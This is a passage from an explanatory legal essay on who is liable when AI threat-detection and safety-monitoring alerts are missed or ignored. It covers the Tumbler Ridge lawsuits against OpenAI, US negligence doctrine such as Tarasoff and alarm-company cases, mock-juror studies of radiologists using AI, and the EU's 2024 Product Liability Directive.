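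Unlike a therapist, a chatbot can't treat anyone, and the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs say that ChatGPT made things worse, so society may lose less if a violent user stops confiding in a chatbot. But a user who is afraid of being reported might switch from ChatGPT to a model running on his own computer, where no company would see his messages.

### The child-protection precedent

The United States already requires online companies to report one kind of danger, child sexual abuse material. Under section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code, a provider that has actual knowledge of apparent material of this kind must report it to the CyberTipline, run by the non-profit National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC forwards the reports to the police. A large provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first offence.

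The statute does not require providers to look for the material, for a constitutional reason. If the government ordered companies to search their users' files, courts might treat the companies as agents of the state, and defendants could ask judges to exclude evidence found without a warrant. But without that requirement, a company can avoid most reports by not looking. In 2023, Apple made 267 reports to NCMEC, while Google made more than a million.

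The same incentive would apply to threats. OpenAI knew about Van Rootselaar only because it was scanning for violence and had people review what it found. If the law required companies to report only the threats they know of, a cautious lawyer might advise scanning less or storing nothing. If it required them to scan, the government would be ordering a search of every user's private conversations. A middle course would require reporting and protect companies that look in good faith and make an honest mistake.

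The volume of reports is also a reason for caution. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 CyberTipline reports for the first half of 2026. The quarterly average is about 300 times the number of referrals the company made over violence between July and September. NCMEC received more than 36 million reports from all sources in 2023 and about 20 million in 2024, when it began letting companies combine related reports.

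Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024) interviewed people at technology companies, at NCMEC and in law enforcement about how they cope with reports of online child abuse for *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*. The number of reports overwhelmed police, but deciding which to investigate first was the bigger problem. Two reports might each describe one person uploading one image, yet only one of them would lead to someone who was currently abusing a child. The statute makes this harder because it largely lets providers decide what information to include.

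Mistaken reports can do lasting harm even when the police handle them well. In 2022, Kashmir Hill of The New York Times described a father in San Francisco who had photographed his toddler's swollen genitals for a doctor at a nurse's request. Google's software flagged the photographs, and the company reported him. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account.

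Threats would be harder to sort than abuse images. Possessing abuse material is a crime, and software can recognise a known image by comparing its digital fingerprint with a list. Most writing about violence is legal, and there is no comparable list of sentences that only killers write. If a duty to report threats produced even a tenth as many reports as OpenAI sends to the CyberTipline, the police would receive about 70 reports a day from that one company instead of two.

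The most useful feature of NCMEC to copy may be its position between the companies and the police. Giansante describes talks between Solomon and Altman about letting Canadian experts assess flagged ChatGPT conversations and decide whether the police need to know. Such a group could take the decision away from a company with a reputation to protect and compare reports from different companies about the same person. It would have to read the private conversations of people who had committed no crime, so it would need strict limits on what it kept. To catch a case like Tumbler Ridge, it would also need a way to ask the local police what they already knew about the user.

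## When negligence law requires someone to act on an alert

No statute clearly required OpenAI to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter, so the victims' lawyers rely largely on negligence law, which makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness. Under the Kansas Supreme Court's decision in *Sall v. T's, Inc.*, a claimant must prove that the defendant owed her a duty, that the defendant breached it, and that the breach caused her an injury. Judges decide whether there was a duty, and juries usually decide whether the defendant breached it, so a company that persuades the judge it owed no duty wins before a jury hears evidence about who read the alert.

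### No general duty to rescue

The common law, the rules that English and American judges have built up case by case, imposes no general duty to rescue. A strong swimmer who watches a stranger drown owes the family no damages. One reason is that requiring people to help strangers restricts their freedom more than forbidding them to hurt strangers. Another is that if twenty people watched from the bank, it would be hard to say which of them should pay damages.

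The rule depends on distinguishing acting badly from failing to act, which is hard to do for monitoring services. *Sommer v. Federal Signal Corp* (Konon, 1994) describes how New York's highest court gave up the distinction in a case about sprinkler inspections. An inspector who overlooks a defect can be described as inspecting badly or as failing to run the test that would have revealed it, and the court saw no reason for liability to depend on the wording. It asked instead whether the defendant had assumed a duty to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to the claimant. The same problem arises with the home-care agency that left Mrs Hale's alert unread, which can be described as doing nothing or as running a monitoring service badly.

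### Special relationships

The best-known exception comes from the Supreme Court of California's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). According to the complaint, Prosenjit Poddar told his psychologist at a university hospital that he was going to kill a young woman, readily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff, when she came home from Brazil. The psychologist told the campus police and sent a letter asking them to help have Poddar committed. Officers detained him, thought he was rational, and let him go when he promised to stay away from her. The psychologist's superior then asked the police to return the letter and ordered that nobody try to confine Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her.

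The court held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect the foreseeable victim if the therapist determines, or under the standards of the profession should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. The relationship with the patient was enough to create this duty, even though the victim was a stranger to the therapist.

In this case, detection and response were already split between different parties. The court let the parents sue the therapists, even though the therapists had alerted the police, because they knew that Poddar was free and had warned neither Tarasoff nor anyone likely to tell her. Justice Mosk, who agreed only in part, doubted that the law should require more than a report to the police. Under the majority's view, a party that passes on an alert and then learns that it hasn't worked may have to alert someone else.

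The therapists' side also argued that predictions of violence are wrong more often than they are right. The majority replied that unnecessary warnings were "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives they might save, but it had discreet warnings in mind and distinguished them from locking a patient up. Sending armed police to a teenager's home is much closer to locking him up than a discreet warning is.

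OpenAI argues in its motion to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge suits that the law did not require it to report the shooter and that it did not have a therapist's duty to warn, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). The company also says that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and advised her to seek professional help more than 500 times. Those figures suggest that the safeguards often worked, but the plaintiffs can also cite them as evidence of how often the software detected a problem.

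A therapist examines the patient and is trained to assess him, while a chatbot company has only text, though sometimes months of it. The nearest equivalent to a therapist's judgement is the decision of the company's human reviewers, so the comparison is stronger if they concluded that a user was dangerous. The comparison may also matter less than it seems, because the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of helping the shooter as well as keeping quiet about him, and a claim about harmful help doesn't need an exception to the no-rescue rule. OpenAI says the plaintiffs have quoted the conversations selectively.

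No American court has yet decided whether OpenAI owed the victims a duty, and the court hearing the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits may not decide that question either. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that the company also wants the cases tried in British Columbia.

Other special relationships are based on control of a place or of the people in it. Hospitals must take care that dangerous patients don't hurt others, and schools must look after their pupils. In 2018, California's highest court held that universities must protect students from foreseeable violence during classes. In that case, staff knew that a student was having delusions about his classmates before he stabbed one of them in a chemistry laboratory.

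That kind of duty is weaker away from the premises. In the Kansas case *Cunningham v. Braum's Ice Cream & Dairy Stores*, two customers injured by a tornado after leaving a shop argued that its staff should have warned them and offered them shelter, but the shop won. By the same logic, a school has less control over a pupil who types a suicide note in her bedroom at midnight than over one who types it in class. But a school that has bought software to read what she types at midnight differs from the shop, which had taken no comparable step to monitor customers after they left.

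### Taking on the job

In *Sall*, the Kansas case that lists the elements of negligence, lightning struck a golfer. The golf course's practice was to watch the weather and sound a horn to call players in. Because it had taken on this job, it had to do it with reasonable care, and the court left a jury to decide whether it had.

Lawyers call this *negligent undertaking*. Section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, covers services that one party provides to another to protect a third. An opinion in the Minnesota Supreme Court's *Bjerke v. Johnson* quotes it in full. Anyone who takes on such a service, paid or unpaid, and should recognise that it is necessary for the third person's protection is liable for physical harm that results from performing it carelessly, if at least one of three conditions holds. The table applies the conditions to Mrs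 Hale's safety vendor, assuming it was careless to send the alert to an inbox that nobody read at night.

| Condition | Does the vendor meet it? |
|---|---|
| Its carelessness increased the risk of harm | Probably not, if she was no worse off than with no monitoring. Yes, if the app told her that help was coming and she stopped trying to get it |
| It took over a duty that the agency owed her | Probably, for noticing emergencies. Not for visiting her |
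| The harm came from reliance on the service | Yes, if the agency cut its night shift because it had bought monitoring, or if her daughter stopped phoning at bedtime |

The third condition is likely to matter most for safety vendors, because customers often buy monitoring so that they can stop doing something else. If a vendor promised in its sales material that the agency could manage with fewer night staff, that material may be evidence that the condition is met.

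The section covers only physical harm to people and property, so it is a poor fit for the fear and humiliation of the students at Kenwood. It also requires more than a stated intention. In *Bell v. Hutsell* (2011), parents had told their son that there was to be no alcohol at his party but did nothing to enforce this. The Illinois Supreme Court held that stating their intention was not a voluntary undertaking.

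OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in a single quarter under its published policy of notifying the police about imminent threats, and those referrals look like an undertaking. If the company had never acted on the policy, it might be only a statement of intention. A future victim would still have to satisfy one of the three conditions. She can't have relied on OpenAI's reviewers if she had never heard of them, but her best argument might be that the police relied on them.

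### How much care is enough

Once there is a duty, a court has to decide how much care it requires. Judge Learned Hand gave a famous answer in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard. A defendant is careless if he leaves out a precaution for which

$$B < P \times L$$

Here $B$ is the burden of the precaution, $P$ is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and $L$ is the size of the loss. A company such as Target might make a similar calculation for itself when it gets an alert, but here $L$ includes everyone's losses, not only the company's own.

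Suppose Mrs Hale's agency gets 120 night-time alerts a year, one in a hundred is real, and a prompt response to a real one prevents an average loss of $250,000. Ignoring an alert therefore carries an expected loss of $2,500. If somebody can check it with a $5 phone call, failing to call is plainly careless. The table covers a year of alerts, using invented costs, and each row counts only the additional loss its precaution would prevent if those in the rows above were already in place.

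| Precaution | Burden per year | Extra loss prevented per year | Careless to omit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send alerts to an on-call carer, who phones the client | $600 | $270,000 | Yes |
| Add a full-time night supervisor, in case the carer misses one | $60,000 | $25,000 | No |
| Send an ambulance every time, without phoning first | $180,000 | $5,000 | No |

As with Target's alerts, the sensible first step is a check that takes little effort. When an alert concerns a threat of violence, the burden of sending armed officers also includes the danger to the person they visit.

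In practice, nobody at the agency knows $P$ unless someone has recorded past alerts and their outcomes. Jurors know that this alert was real, which makes it hard for them to imagine how it looked among a hundred false ones. Most jurors never see the formula. Judges normally ask them what a reasonable person would have done or, if the defendant is a doctor or therapist, what a competent member of the profession would have done.

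### Lessons from alarm companies

Burglar and fire alarm companies separated detection from response long before AI. Typically, sensors in the customer's building signal a central station, where a dispatcher calls the fire brigade or the police.

The New York Court of Appeals' *Sommer v. Federal Signal Corp* (1992) concerned a fire in a 42-storey Manhattan building. On a Saturday, the building's staff asked the monitoring company, Holmes Protection, to stop passing on alarms because of building work. Holmes restored the service that night, but the chief engineer didn't know this and phoned on Monday morning to have it restored. The confused dispatcher, allegedly an untrained substitute, concluded that he wanted it switched off. Fire signals began to arrive seven to nine minutes later, and the dispatcher ignored them. Other people reported the fire, but only some minutes later, and the owner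 claimed more than $7 million in damages.

Holmes argued that the dispute was only about its contract. The court held that the law imposed a duty of care on Holmes independently of the contract because, as Konon explains, careless fire monitoring can have catastrophic consequences for the public. The contract excused Holmes from liability for ordinary negligence, so the owner had to show *gross negligence*, meaning reckless indifference to the rights of others. The court left it to a jury to decide whether the dispatcher had been reckless or had simply made a mistake.

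Ignoring an alarm is often not enough to prove gross negligence. In one burglary case, an employee twice failed to respond to a signal despite a reminder that sounded every hour, and the New York Appellate Division called this "clearly ordinary negligence".

Courts treat a company more seriously when it knows its system is failing and tells no one. In *Abacus Fed. Sav. Bank v ADT Sec. Servs., Inc* (2012), a New York Court of Appeals case, burglars spent several hours cutting into a bank's vault with blowtorches, and no alarm reached the police. The bank alleged that its two alarm companies had known of malfunctions for weeks or months, including 17 phone-line failures in the previous three months, and had told nobody at the branch. The court held that this, if true, would be gross negligence. But it declined to find a duty outside the contract, although it had found one in the fire case.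 Software that monitors people for strokes or suicides seems closer to a fire alarm than a burglar alarm, because lives depend on it.

The case most like Mrs Hale's concerned a frozen pipe. Security Sales & Integration's *Court to Determine if Alarm Company Was Willfully and Wantonly Negligent* describes an alarm company that received a low-temperature signal from a house and apparently called either a disconnected number or nobody. The damage came to $250,000. A federal appeals court revived the claim because the trial judge had confused "willful and wanton negligence" with gross negligence, so a claim like this can depend on how a state defines its legal terms.

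### Vendor, deployer and provider

A *vendor that warned the deployer* has a good defence if it did what it had agreed to do. Mrs Hale's vendor had agreed to email the agency, and did so within a minute. But a court might find that a reasonable vendor of emergency monitoring would have asked who reads the inbox at night. The vendor's position becomes much worse if it learns from its logs that nobody has opened a night-time alert for six months, because it then knows, as the alarm companies in *Abacus* allegedly did, that the protection isn't working.

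A *deployer that ignored the warning* has the weakest position. The agency had agreed to care for Mrs Hale and could have paid $5 to have someone phone her. It can cite the number of false alarms to excuse a slow or cautious response, but not to excuse having nobody on duty. A school or hospital is in a similar position during its normal hours.

A *provider that knew and told nobody* may owe the least, even if its conduct is the worst. Suppose Mrs Hale had typed her message into a public chatbot, and a reviewer at the company had read it and closed the case. The provider had not promised her care and had no control over her home. Nobody relied on the reviewer, because nobody knew about him. Her lawyers would have to argue that providing a chatbot creates a special relationship with its users.

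In California they would probably have to win that argument first. The Supreme Court of California listed several considerations in *Tarasoff*, including how foreseeable the harm was and how heavy a burden the duty would impose, but in 2021 it held that such considerations can only limit a duty to protect someone from a third party, not create one. The law therefore puts the most pressure on the agency, which already knew Mrs Hale, and the least on a provider that might be the only one to know about the danger.

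### The main defences

Mrs Hale must show that the breach made a difference because earlier treatment would probably have helped. The carer found her almost nine hours after she typed the message. If prompt treatment would have given her a one-in-three chance of avoiding the damage, she receives no compensation under the traditional rule, because she would probably have suffered the damage anyway. Some states would instead award her a third of her loss for the lost chance.

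**A later actor broke the chain of causation.** The vendor can argue that the agency's failure to read its inbox caused the harm, rather than the vendor's email. Courts accept this defence when the later conduct was extraordinary. They usually reject it when the risk of that conduct is what made the first party careless, and it is not extraordinary for an office inbox to go unread on a Friday night. Omnilert could similarly argue that the Kenwood principal broke the chain by reporting an alert that safety staff had cancelled. The students could reply that a cancellation notice that is easy to miss makes that mistake more likely.

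The defence has succeeded in false-alarm cases. The Florida District Court of Appeal (1994) ruled for the defendants after a fire engine answering a false alarm at a hotel collided with a man and killed him. The trade magazine SDM describes a case that an alarm company also won, in which the court feared making people liable for accidentally setting off a fire alarm at home. But a road accident has little to do with the content of an alarm. If software wrongly reports that a student has a gun and police make a dangerous stop, the stop results directly from that report.

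A company may argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has used this defence in a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned. The argument is hard to make after an alert, since an alert is a written prediction of the harm. Showing that 99 of its last 100 alerts were wrong helps a company to show that it acted reasonably, but it doesn't make the harm predicted by the one correct alert unforeseeable.

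**The responder is a public body.** American courts often hold that emergency services owe their duties to the public rather than to individuals, as in the ruling summarised in New York Appellate Digest's *25 Minute Response Time by Fire Department Was Not Actionable*. In *Roe v. Kansas Dept. of SRS*, the Kansas Court of Appeals applied the same rule to a child-protection agency that must investigate reports of abuse, although the agency can take on a duty to an individual through an affirmative act or agreement. A New York court let a claim continue because a fire crew had given assurances to the people whose house was burning (summarised in New York Appellate Digest).

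In *Tarasoff*, the police owed the victim no duty to warn her, and a statute protected them from liability for releasing Poddar. In 2015, the UK Supreme Court similarly held that the police owed no duty in negligence to Joanna Michael, who had told an emergency operator that her former partner was threatening to kill her. The operator passed the call to a neighbouring police force without mentioning the threat, the second force gave it a lower priority, and her former partner killed her before officers arrived. When an outside responder fails, the victim therefore usually has to seek compensation from the private companies earlier in the chain.

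Section 230, an American statute, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. It was written for websites that carry their users' posts, and courts have not settled whether it protects a company from claims about text that its own model generates. It also may not protect a company that fails to warn users of a danger it knows about. In 2016, a federal appeals court in California held that Section 230 did not bar a rape victim's claim that the owner of a modelling website should have warned users. The owner allegedly knew that two men were using the site to find women to rape. The court did not decide whether the owner had a duty to warn.

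### When one of the parties can't pay

Suppose Mrs Hale wins and a jury sets her loss at $1,000,000. The jury assigns 60% of the fault to the agency, 30% to the safety vendor and 10% to the model provider. The agency is insolvent and uninsured.

Under *several-only* liability, each party owes only its own share. The plaintiff collects $300,000 from the vendor and $100,000 from the provider, and does not recover the other $600,000. Under *joint and several* liability, she can collect the whole $1,000,000 from either.

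Many states mix the two rules. Konon describes New York's version, in which a defendant with half the fault or less is liable only for its own share of non-economic losses such as pain and suffering, unless it acted with reckless disregard for others' safety. The last row of the table assumes that Mrs Hale's loss consists of $400,000 for medical care and other economic costs and $600,000 for pain and suffering.

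| Rule | Most the vendor can owe her | Most the provider can owe her | What she recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several only | $300,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Joint and several | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| New York's mixture | $580,000 | $460,000 | $640,000 |

A defendant that pays more than its share can claim *contribution* from the others. If the provider paid the full $1,000,000, it could recover the vendor's $300,000 share, but it would still have paid $700,000 for 10% of the fault. Some states divide the insolvent party's share among the rest in proportion to their fault, so the vendor would pay $750,000 and the provider $250,000.

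A contract can also limit this sharing. In *Sommer*, the building owner had agreed to excuse Holmes's ordinary negligence, so it could claim contribution from Holmes towards the tenants' losses only if Holmes had been grossly negligent. The makers and installers of the alarm equipment had made no such agreement, so they needed to show only ordinary negligence.

Joint liability gives a vendor a strong reason to find out whether its customer has anyone on duty at night, because the vendor may have to pay for the customer's failure. It also gives the vendor a reason not to sell to small agencies with little insurance, whose clients might then get no monitoring. Several-only liability avoids this problem, but the injured person then bears the risk that the agency can't pay, even though she knows the least about its finances.

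### How jurors judge a missed AI finding

Jurors often decide whether ignoring an alert was careless. To test jurors' reactions, Michael Bernstein and colleagues ran a randomised study, published in NEJM AI in 2025, in which 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Some versions involved no AI, while in others the AI had either missed the abnormality too or found it. Further versions also gave the AI's error rates.

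AZmed, which sells radiology software, reports in *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits* that 72.9% of participants found against the radiologist when the AI had flagged what he missed. Participants were less severe when the AI had missed it too. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) quotes Bernstein's warning that missing something the AI found "could be worse" for radiologists than missing it without AI.

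AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants were more lenient towards a radiologist who had disagreed with the AI when they were told how often it was wrong. This suggests that a school or hospital should keep a record of its false alarms, since a jury that hears only about the one correct alert may not understand why anyone doubted it.

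The same research group then varied how many times the radiologist looked at the scan. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, which left the patient with irreversible brain damage. He made the same mistake in both versions, but nearly 75% found that he had failed in his duty of care when he had looked at the scan once, compared with 53% when he had looked twice. With so few participants, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 33 percentage points, though even 11 points would matter to a hospital's insurer.

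An earlier experiment had a similar result. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four scenarios in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI system's advice and the patient was harmed. Participants judged doctors who accepted advice to give standard care less harshly than those who rejected it. When the advice was to give unusual care, rejecting it did not similarly reduce how harshly they judged the doctor.

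Unlike real jurors, these participants did not hear from lawyers and expert witnesses or deliberate with each other. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that court-appointed experts decide these questions instead of lay jurors in some countries, so the results may not apply there. Jurors might also be more lenient with a head teacher who missed an alert while running a school than with a radiologist, whose whole job is to examine the scan.

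### Does liability for knowing discourage looking?

An organisation may prefer not to receive alerts if ignoring one could lose it a lawsuit. The mock-juror figures give a rough idea of how strong this incentive is. Suppose a hospital's radiologists would miss 100 abnormalities without AI, every patient would sue, and half would win, so the hospital would lose 50 cases. It then buys software that flags 80 of the 100. If the radiologists wrongly dismiss 20 of those flags, the hospital loses about 15 of the resulting cases at the 73% rate, plus 10 of the 20 cases the software didn't flag, for a total of about 25. The software would increase the hospital's liability only if the radiologists dismissed about 55 or more of the 80 correct flags.

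But most injured patients never sue, and a saved AI finding gives them a better reason to. If a flagged miss were three times as likely to lead to a lawsuit as an unflagged one, dismissing 19 of the 80 flags would leave the hospital worse off. The incentive not to look therefore grows as staff ignore more correct alerts, so it is strongest in the organisations whose failures most need to come to light.

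An organisation can also look and keep no record of what it finds. *Radiologist burnout*, a 2026 review, notes that some institutions store AI findings permanently with the images, and cites a survey in which over 52% of breast-imaging specialists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* tested whether such records affect decisions. Radiologists read 90 chest X-rays with AI results they believed would either stay in the patient's file or be deleted. Wrong AI results misled them less when they expected deletion. Only a few radiologists from one site took part, and they knew nobody could sue them, but the experiment suggests that permanent records can make people more likely to agree with the software even when it is wrong.

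The majority in *Tarasoff* dealt with part of this problem by holding therapists responsible for dangers they should have recognised, as well as those they did. Justice Mosk would have held therapists liable only if they had actually predicted the violence, because he thought such predictions too unreliable. His rule is fairer to someone who makes an honest mistake, but it gives therapists a reason to avoid asking awkward questions.

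Courts have also held companies liable for failing to install a detector. In 1932, Hand's court held the owner of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios and so missed the weather warnings. Few tugboat companies supplied radios at the time, but the court held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. A home-care agency that refused to buy inexpensive monitoring because it feared what it might learn could be held liable for the same reason. A chatbot company that owes no duty to the people its users threaten would not face that risk.

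## Product liability along the supply chain

In a product liability claim, the injured person must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused her injury. Unlike in a negligence claim, she doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. A bottle maker with excellent quality control is still liable when one of its bottles explodes in a customer's hand. Bystanders can claim too, because the claim doesn't depend on any relationship with the manufacturer.

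These rules cover companies that make or supply products, so someone harmed after a school ignores an alert usually cannot use them against the school.

The European Union's new product liability rules, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), apply to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the date as 9 December, but a correction in May 2026 changed it to close a one-day gap between the old rules and the new. Older products stay under a 1985 directive unless a later update changes them so much that the law treats them as new.

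### Software, components and updates

Article 4 of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) counts software as a product. The preamble extends this to software that customers use over the internet and treats AI companies as manufacturers. The directive exempts free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

Information is not a product either. In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper containing a wrong health tip about horseradish was not a defective product. A safety vendor's argument that an alert is also just information would look weak, because the new directive's preamble gives a smoke alarm as an example of a product that courts should judge partly by whether it prevents damage, and a smoke alarm only informs people.

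The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product. A language model inside a detection tool is a component, and so is a *related service*. This is a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions. The preamble gives the example of a health monitoring service that relies on a device's sensors. But the directive doesn't cover services as such, and it is unclear how it treats human reviewers. If a reviewer at Omnilert discards a picture of a real gun, an injured student would have to argue that the review is part of a digital service and not ordinary human work.

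Manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that a defect arose after the product went on sale. Article 11 removes that defence for defects caused by software, updates or missing safety updates within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control for as long as it can supply updates. Suppose an update to the model makes Mrs Hale's assistant give dangerous advice about missed pills. The integrator would probably be liable along with the provider, even though it cannot inspect the model, because it chose to build its app on a model that the provider keeps updating.

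*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* criticises this kind of result, arguing that placing the full burden on one party makes it liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. But the paper is about regulatory duties. When the issue is compensation, the integrator can pay the injured person and then try to recover the money from the provider. The integrator loses that right only if it agreed to waive the right and the software component came from a small company.

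### Proving a defect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider its design, its instructions, its foreseeable use and the other products people are likely to use with it. If the product's purpose is to prevent damage, they also consider any failure to do so.

That last factor is only one consideration among several, so a missed danger is not always a defect. A smoke alarm that stays silent in a burning kitchen has plainly failed, but a classifier that catches nine threats in ten will miss the tenth even when it works as designed. A court would have to decide whether the public is entitled to expect better. The vendor's advertising would count as part of the product's presentation. Warnings in the small print would give the vendor limited protection, since a warning cannot make an otherwise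 defective product safe.

Victims rarely have the evidence to prove a defect in software. Article 9 therefore lets a claimant with a plausible case ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. A court must presume a defect in three situations:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence
- the product breaches mandatory safety rules that exist to prevent that kind of harm
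- the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or foreseeable use

Once the claimant has established a defect, the court also presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the damage. The preamble's examples of such difficulty include having to explain the inner workings of an AI system. Manufacturers can rebut all of these presumptions.

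Disclosure covers only evidence the defendant still has, and a company that deletes its logs after a month may have none left by the time a family finds a lawyer. The directive also doesn't regulate disclosure by third parties. If the victim sues only the vendor, national procedure determines whether she can require the school to disclose when somebody opened the alert.

### A threat at a school

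Suppose that in 2027 a secondary school in Vilnius, Lithuania, begins scanning what pupils type on school laptops. On Monday, a boy types that he will stab his classmate Lina on Thursday, and he does. One company supplied the language model, a safety vendor built it into a detection tool, an installer set up the tool, and the school's staff receive the alerts. The table shows whom Lina could sue.

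| Party | The tool misses the threat | The alert is unclear | The school ignores a clear alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Liable if a defect in the model made the tool defective | Liable only if the model caused the confusion | Not liable under the directive |
| Safety vendor | Liable if the miss amounts to a defect | Probably liable | Usually not liable under the directive |
| Installer | Liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modified the tool or sold it under its own name; otherwise national fault rules | The same | Little to answer for |
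| School | National fault rules | National fault rules | National fault rules |

If the tool misses the message, the vendor is the obvious defendant. If the vendor were based outside the EU, Lina could also sue the tool's importer or the vendor's authorised representative. The model provider has a defence if the fault lay in the tool's design, for example because the vendor set the threshold too high. The installer provided a service, so it is liable under the directive only if it took on a manufacturer's role or, as a seller, failed to identify a responsible company within a month of being asked.

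Lina must also show that an alert would have protected her. A court might presume this, but the vendor could answer that the school had opened none of its last 200 alerts. The vendor could therefore avoid liability because of the school's neglect, even though its own product failed.

Lina's claim against the vendor is stronger if the alert was unclear. Suppose its subject line is "Content event 4417", the threat appears only after three clicks, and the deputy head leaves it until Friday. The preamble treats a user's lapse of concentration as part of foreseeable use, so a vendor can't assume that busy staff will study every message. Under Article 13, someone else's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability, so Lina could collect the whole sum from the vendor even if a court put 70% of the blame on the school. The vendor would then have to pursue the school under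 Lithuanian law. It couldn't rely on a liability cap in its contract with the school either, because Article 15 bars contract terms that limit what an injured person can recover.

In the third case, the deputy head reads a message on Monday with the subject line "Threat to stab a named pupil on Thursday" and does nothing. The tool worked as intended, so it has no defect, and the school is not one of the manufacturers, importers and suppliers that Article 8 makes liable. Article 2 leaves other claims to national law, so Lina would have to prove that the school was careless, possibly under special rules for public bodies. Other countries also keep fault-based liability alongside the strict rules, as the consultancy IBF Solutions explains for section 823(1) of the German Civil Code.

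Lina's lawyers could also argue against the vendor that the tool sent a single email about a stabbing and then stopped, whereas a smoke alarm keeps sounding. A vendor can foresee that an email may go unread, so a court might find an emergency tool defective if it did nothing when nobody opened the alert. But the deputy head did open this one, so Lina would have to argue that a second alert would have changed his mind.

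A school that built its own detector might be liable for the tool's defects as well as for its own carelessness, because Article 4 counts anyone who develops a product for their own use as a manufacturer.

### What the directive leaves out

The directive covers death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of private data. Purely financial losses, invasions of privacy and discrimination are not enough on their own to support a claim. The banks that sued Target could not have used the directive to recover the cost of replacing cards. The Kenwood students feared for their lives but do not mention lasting physical injuries, so they would probably need a medical diagnosis of psychological harm.

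So under the directive, vendors face much more liability for missed dangers than for false alarms. A vendor may have to pay for a lifetime of medical care if its tool misses a knife, but may owe nothing to a teenager who is handcuffed because of a false alarm. This gives vendors another reason to set thresholds low.

Lina's rights also depend on Lithuania having turned the directive into national law, because private individuals generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from less than four months before the deadline, lists only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain)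 had made no known progress.

Some countries have acted since, but not all in time. Germany already had a bill in parliament, and on 1 December Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, told readers to expect the new rules on the 9th. Austria's consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported on 4 December that the government had still not sent a bill to parliament.

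Member states generally can't make the rules stricter or weaker, but their drafts differ. Reed Smith points out that Finland and Sweden use less demanding language for when proof is "excessively difficult", which would help claimants. Finland will also use an option in the directive to keep manufacturers liable for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. An unforeseeable failure of an AI model could therefore lead to compensation in Finland but not in Germany.

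### The AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, on 28 September 2022 to help victims bring fault-based claims under national law. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume a link between a defendant's fault and what the system did or failed to do.

In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI liability directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" (ITPro, *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*). According to Baker McKenzie (2026), this returns fault-based AI claims to national tort law. Axel Voss, the German conservative responsible for the file in the European Parliament, warned of a "Wild West". But his own political group joined the liberals and a right-wing group in rejecting the proposal in another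 committee (Bird & Bird, *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*).

A study the Parliament published that July found both directives inadequate for high-risk AI and recommended strict liability instead, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems*. In December 2025, Parliament's legal affairs committee voted against taking the Commission to court over the withdrawal (Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*).

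The dispute came up again on 22 October 2026 in a Strasbourg debate on global AI rules. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed national governments for the withdrawal and said the AI Act and the product liability directive already cover some aspects of liability. Brando Benifei, an Italian socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, had argued in an interview that fines under the Act punish companies but do not compensate victims, who still struggle to prove fault and causation.

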